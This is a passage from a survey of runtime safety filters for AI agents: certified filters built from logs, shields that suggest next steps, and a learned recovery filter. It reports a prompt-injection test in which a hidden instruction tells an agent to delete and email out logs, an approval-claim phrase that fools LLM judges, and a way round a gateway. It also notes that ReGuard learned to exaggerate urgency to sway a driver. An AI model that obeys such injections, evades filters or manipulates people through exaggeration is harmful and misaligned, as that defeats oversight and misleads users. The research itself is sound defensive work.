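Engineers first choose a short list of true-or-false facts and use their current values, instead of the transcript, as the state. In Baheri and Wei's file-system test, the four facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. These facts give 16 possible states, and with six possible calls there are 96 pairs of state and call.

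The guarantee requires four assumptions:

- Once the facts and the next call are known, the rest of the transcript does not help to predict what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can always stop safely with a special call, HALT, which hands the task to a human.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model issued it.

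Engineers must also list every result each call could have, although they don't need to know the probabilities. The guarantee fails if the list omits a possible result, while including an impossible one only makes the filter stricter. Stopping safely can also be hard, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### Bounding the risk from logs

For each pair of state and call, the method counts how often each result followed in the logs. These frequencies are only estimates, so it considers every set of probabilities close enough to them. The differences from the estimates, added up over all results, may be at most

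β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of logged calls used for the pair, k is the number of possible results and R is the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities lie within this distance of their estimates for all pairs at once.

The next step, robust value iteration, works backwards from harm, as reachability analysis does. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For each state s that is neither unsafe nor halted,

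V_k(s) = max over permitted a of max over q of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where k now counts the remaining calls and q ranges over the probabilities that the logs allow for call a. V stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after HALT. The inner maximum is easy to find, because the worst q shifts up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous ones.

V_k(s) is an upper limit on the probability of harm within k calls. The calculation assumes that the model makes the most harmful permitted call at every step, so the limit holds even if the model is trying to cause harm. Developers can therefore replace the model without recalculating the limit, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

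*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent's situation with true-or-false facts, but learns the probabilities from the monitored agent's behaviour. Its monitor intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks. The predictions depend on how that agent behaves, so they may not hold for a new model.

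Logs raise a statistical problem, because earlier results influence which calls the agent makes later. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n for each pair before looking at the data and use exactly the pair's first n calls. If a pair has fewer than n calls, the method allows any probability for each listed result. It then treats an untried call that could cause harm as certain to cause it. The logs don't need to contain any disasters, but the engineers must have listed harm as a possible result.

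The software builds the filter by first permitting every call in every state, then forbidding calls one at a time, each in a particular state. It prioritises the restrictions that reduce risk most while interfering little with normal tasks, and stops when the risk is within the chosen limit. A filter that meets the limit always exists, because permitting only HALT reduces the risk to zero, but the search may not find the least restrictive one.

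### The price of never having seen a failure

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and a certain call either works or causes irreversible harm. The logs contain 1,000 such calls, none of them harmful, and the engineers want 95% confidence. Then k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, so

β = √(0.002 · ln 4,000) ≈ 0.129.

The method must allow for half of this, a 6.4% risk of harm per call, even though the call has never failed. For a task with ten such calls, the upper bound on total risk is almost 50%. To lower the bound to 0.1% per call, β must fall to 0.002, which takes about four million logged calls for that pair alone.

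So many calls are needed mostly because of the formula, in which β shrinks only with the square root of n, even when no call fails. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which take the observed number of failures into account. With the same 100 pairs and confidence, 1,000 calls without a failure would bound the risk at about 0.8%, and about 8,300 would bound it at 0.1%. Its samples come from a simulator that can repeat any call as often as necessary. Baheri and Wei's formula is looser, but it also works when the probabilities vary somewhat with the agent's history.

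### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid with known probabilities, where an agent had to walk around a hazard and sometimes slipped. Using 12,000 logged runs, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. It forbade 50.5% of the pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used all the data instead of an amount fixed in advance. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit.

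In the file-system test, the agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change in the protected directory. It could cause harm either by giving itself write permission before confirmation and then changing or deleting files, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that did neither.

The filter forbade 4.2% of the pairs, and an adversary could not cause harm. A simpler filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten observations was safe but ruled out 80.2% of the pairs.

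They then put seven controllers behind the filter without adjusting it: the scripted agent and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with each size run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out, an attack known as prompt injection. The table shows five of the controllers.

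| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Successful, no filter | Successful, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, more random | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

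With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.29% on average across controllers, or 2% for any one controller.

The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter because the test allowed another call after a refusal. The model tended to try to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked this, it obtained the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode.

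These are small models from 2024. The theorem also covers stronger models, but those may be better at finding harmful effects that the chosen facts leave out.

### When a fact is missing or wrong

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a plausible example of such an effect. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one. A filter that checks only the path in a delete command may classify the command as outside the protected directory even though the command also deletes protected files. The certificate would then be wrong, no matter how many logs supported it.

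Engineers can use logs to detect some missing facts. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped predict the next one when the current state and call were already known. With all four facts, they found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 pairs they could test. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7 pairs. Engineers can also allow for a small remaining dependence η, which raises the risk limit by at most Tη/2 for a task of T calls. With η = 0.02 and ten calls, the increase is at most 10 percentage points.

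Every call must also pass through the filter. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's calls from outside the agent's own computer. According to the paper, a compromised agent with built-in tools can bypass the gateway, and calls that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Baheri and Wei's filter catches one such combination, a deletion followed by sending data, but only because the engineers anticipated it.

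Some rules depend on facts that require judgement. In an example from Ray, an assistant handles email and payments. Enforcing a limit on daily transfers to each recipient takes only a running total, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data takes a judge that can make mistakes.

Ray tested 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of attacks, the judge Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of harmless instructions. For a 5% limit, every judge had to block everything, because Ray set each threshold on only half of the attacks, too few to support that limit. Adding a short phrase that claimed administrator approval raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested with it.

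Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In another of Ray's tests, a filter reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but it also blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. When Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without the filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. Logs of an unfiltered agent are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work behind a filter. Baheri and Wei's risk limit avoids this problem by allowing for every possible sequence of proposals, but it can't be used to predict how many tasks the agent will complete.

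### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that receives only refusals may keep repeating the same blocked call. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a shield that also suggests a permitted next step. It enforces procedures from a written manual, such as a company's travel rules. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns the formulas into a game, as for other shields. For example, the rule that an agent must check the distance before booking becomes

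¬book W check,

where W ("weak until") forbids booking until the check takes place, or forever if it never does.

The game also records duties, such as making the requested booking. The shield reminds the agent of unfinished duties and prevents it from ending the task until it has completed them or reached a limit on the number of calls. Another program checks details such as the ticket class and can propose a corrected call.

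Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. In banking tasks, text feedback from the shield raised this share from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6. In retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23% to 26% for Haiku 4.5.

The game follows its formulas exactly, but Anand and colleagues do not guarantee that the formulas match the manual. They check the translation against test cases written by another language model. A further model converts free-text results into facts while the agent works, and it can make mistakes too.

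### Learning to recover

For some agents, refusing to act is itself dangerous. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output does not stop the car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore trained a filter, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

ReGuard is a small language model with a billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. Its internal representation of the text serves as the latent state, as in the camera-based filters for robots. Pandya and colleagues trained it in simulators with the discounted reachability equation of Fisac and colleagues. The margin measures consequences, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than whether the text sounds dangerous. For each possible action, ReGuard estimates the smallest margin that will follow. If the estimate for the agent's proposed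 action is too low, ReGuard substitutes its own choice.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) also applies reachability analysis to a language model's latent states, but its failure set consists of harmful responses. The method predicts whether the text a model is generating will become harmful and can steer the model away from harmful output.

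Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard in three settings. In the first, a simulated car had to pass two obstacles without leaving the road. They let each method steer for the whole drive to see how well its recovery actions worked.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
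| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones might do better. ReGuard's main weakness was overestimating its ability to recover. Of the actions from which its recovery would fail, it classified only 56% as unsafe.

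The same filter then guarded three driving agents of different sizes and gave the highest success rate with each. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The retrained LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a real car cannot do. Adding a recovery policy helped little, even one that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own, because it was often too late to recover by the time the next action would cause a crash.

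In the second setting, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models managed four or five.

In the third, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of successful drives from 45% to 64%. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver. It learned to stress the danger and to write the recommended action in capitals. The margin measures only the car's distance from obstacles and the road's edges, so the training does not penalise exaggeration.

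### Which harms the filters can reach

Both approaches can guard against deleted files and excessive spending if software can measure the harm. Baheri and Wei's filter needs a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs, and enough other facts to predict that harm. ReGuard needs a simulator that reports the outcome during training. It can then learn warning signs that nobody has listed, but it has no formal guarantee. *SafeMCP* (2026) also learns to predict the next state, and hides tools that could cause irreversible harm in that state.

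How well a filter guards payments depends on what people specify. It can easily block transfers to unknown accounts or above a daily limit. But if an approved supplier's invoice is forged, the payment may satisfy both rules. To catch the forgery, Baheri and Wei's filter would need a fact recording whether the invoice is genuine, and a learned filter would need correctly labeled simulated forgeries.

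Harm that occurs through a person's beliefs is even harder to guard against. ReGuard could learn to advise a driver because the simulator recorded every collision, but an assistant that gives medical or financial advice may never get data on what the user did with it. Rules about leaked secrets often require comparing different runs, which neither filter does.
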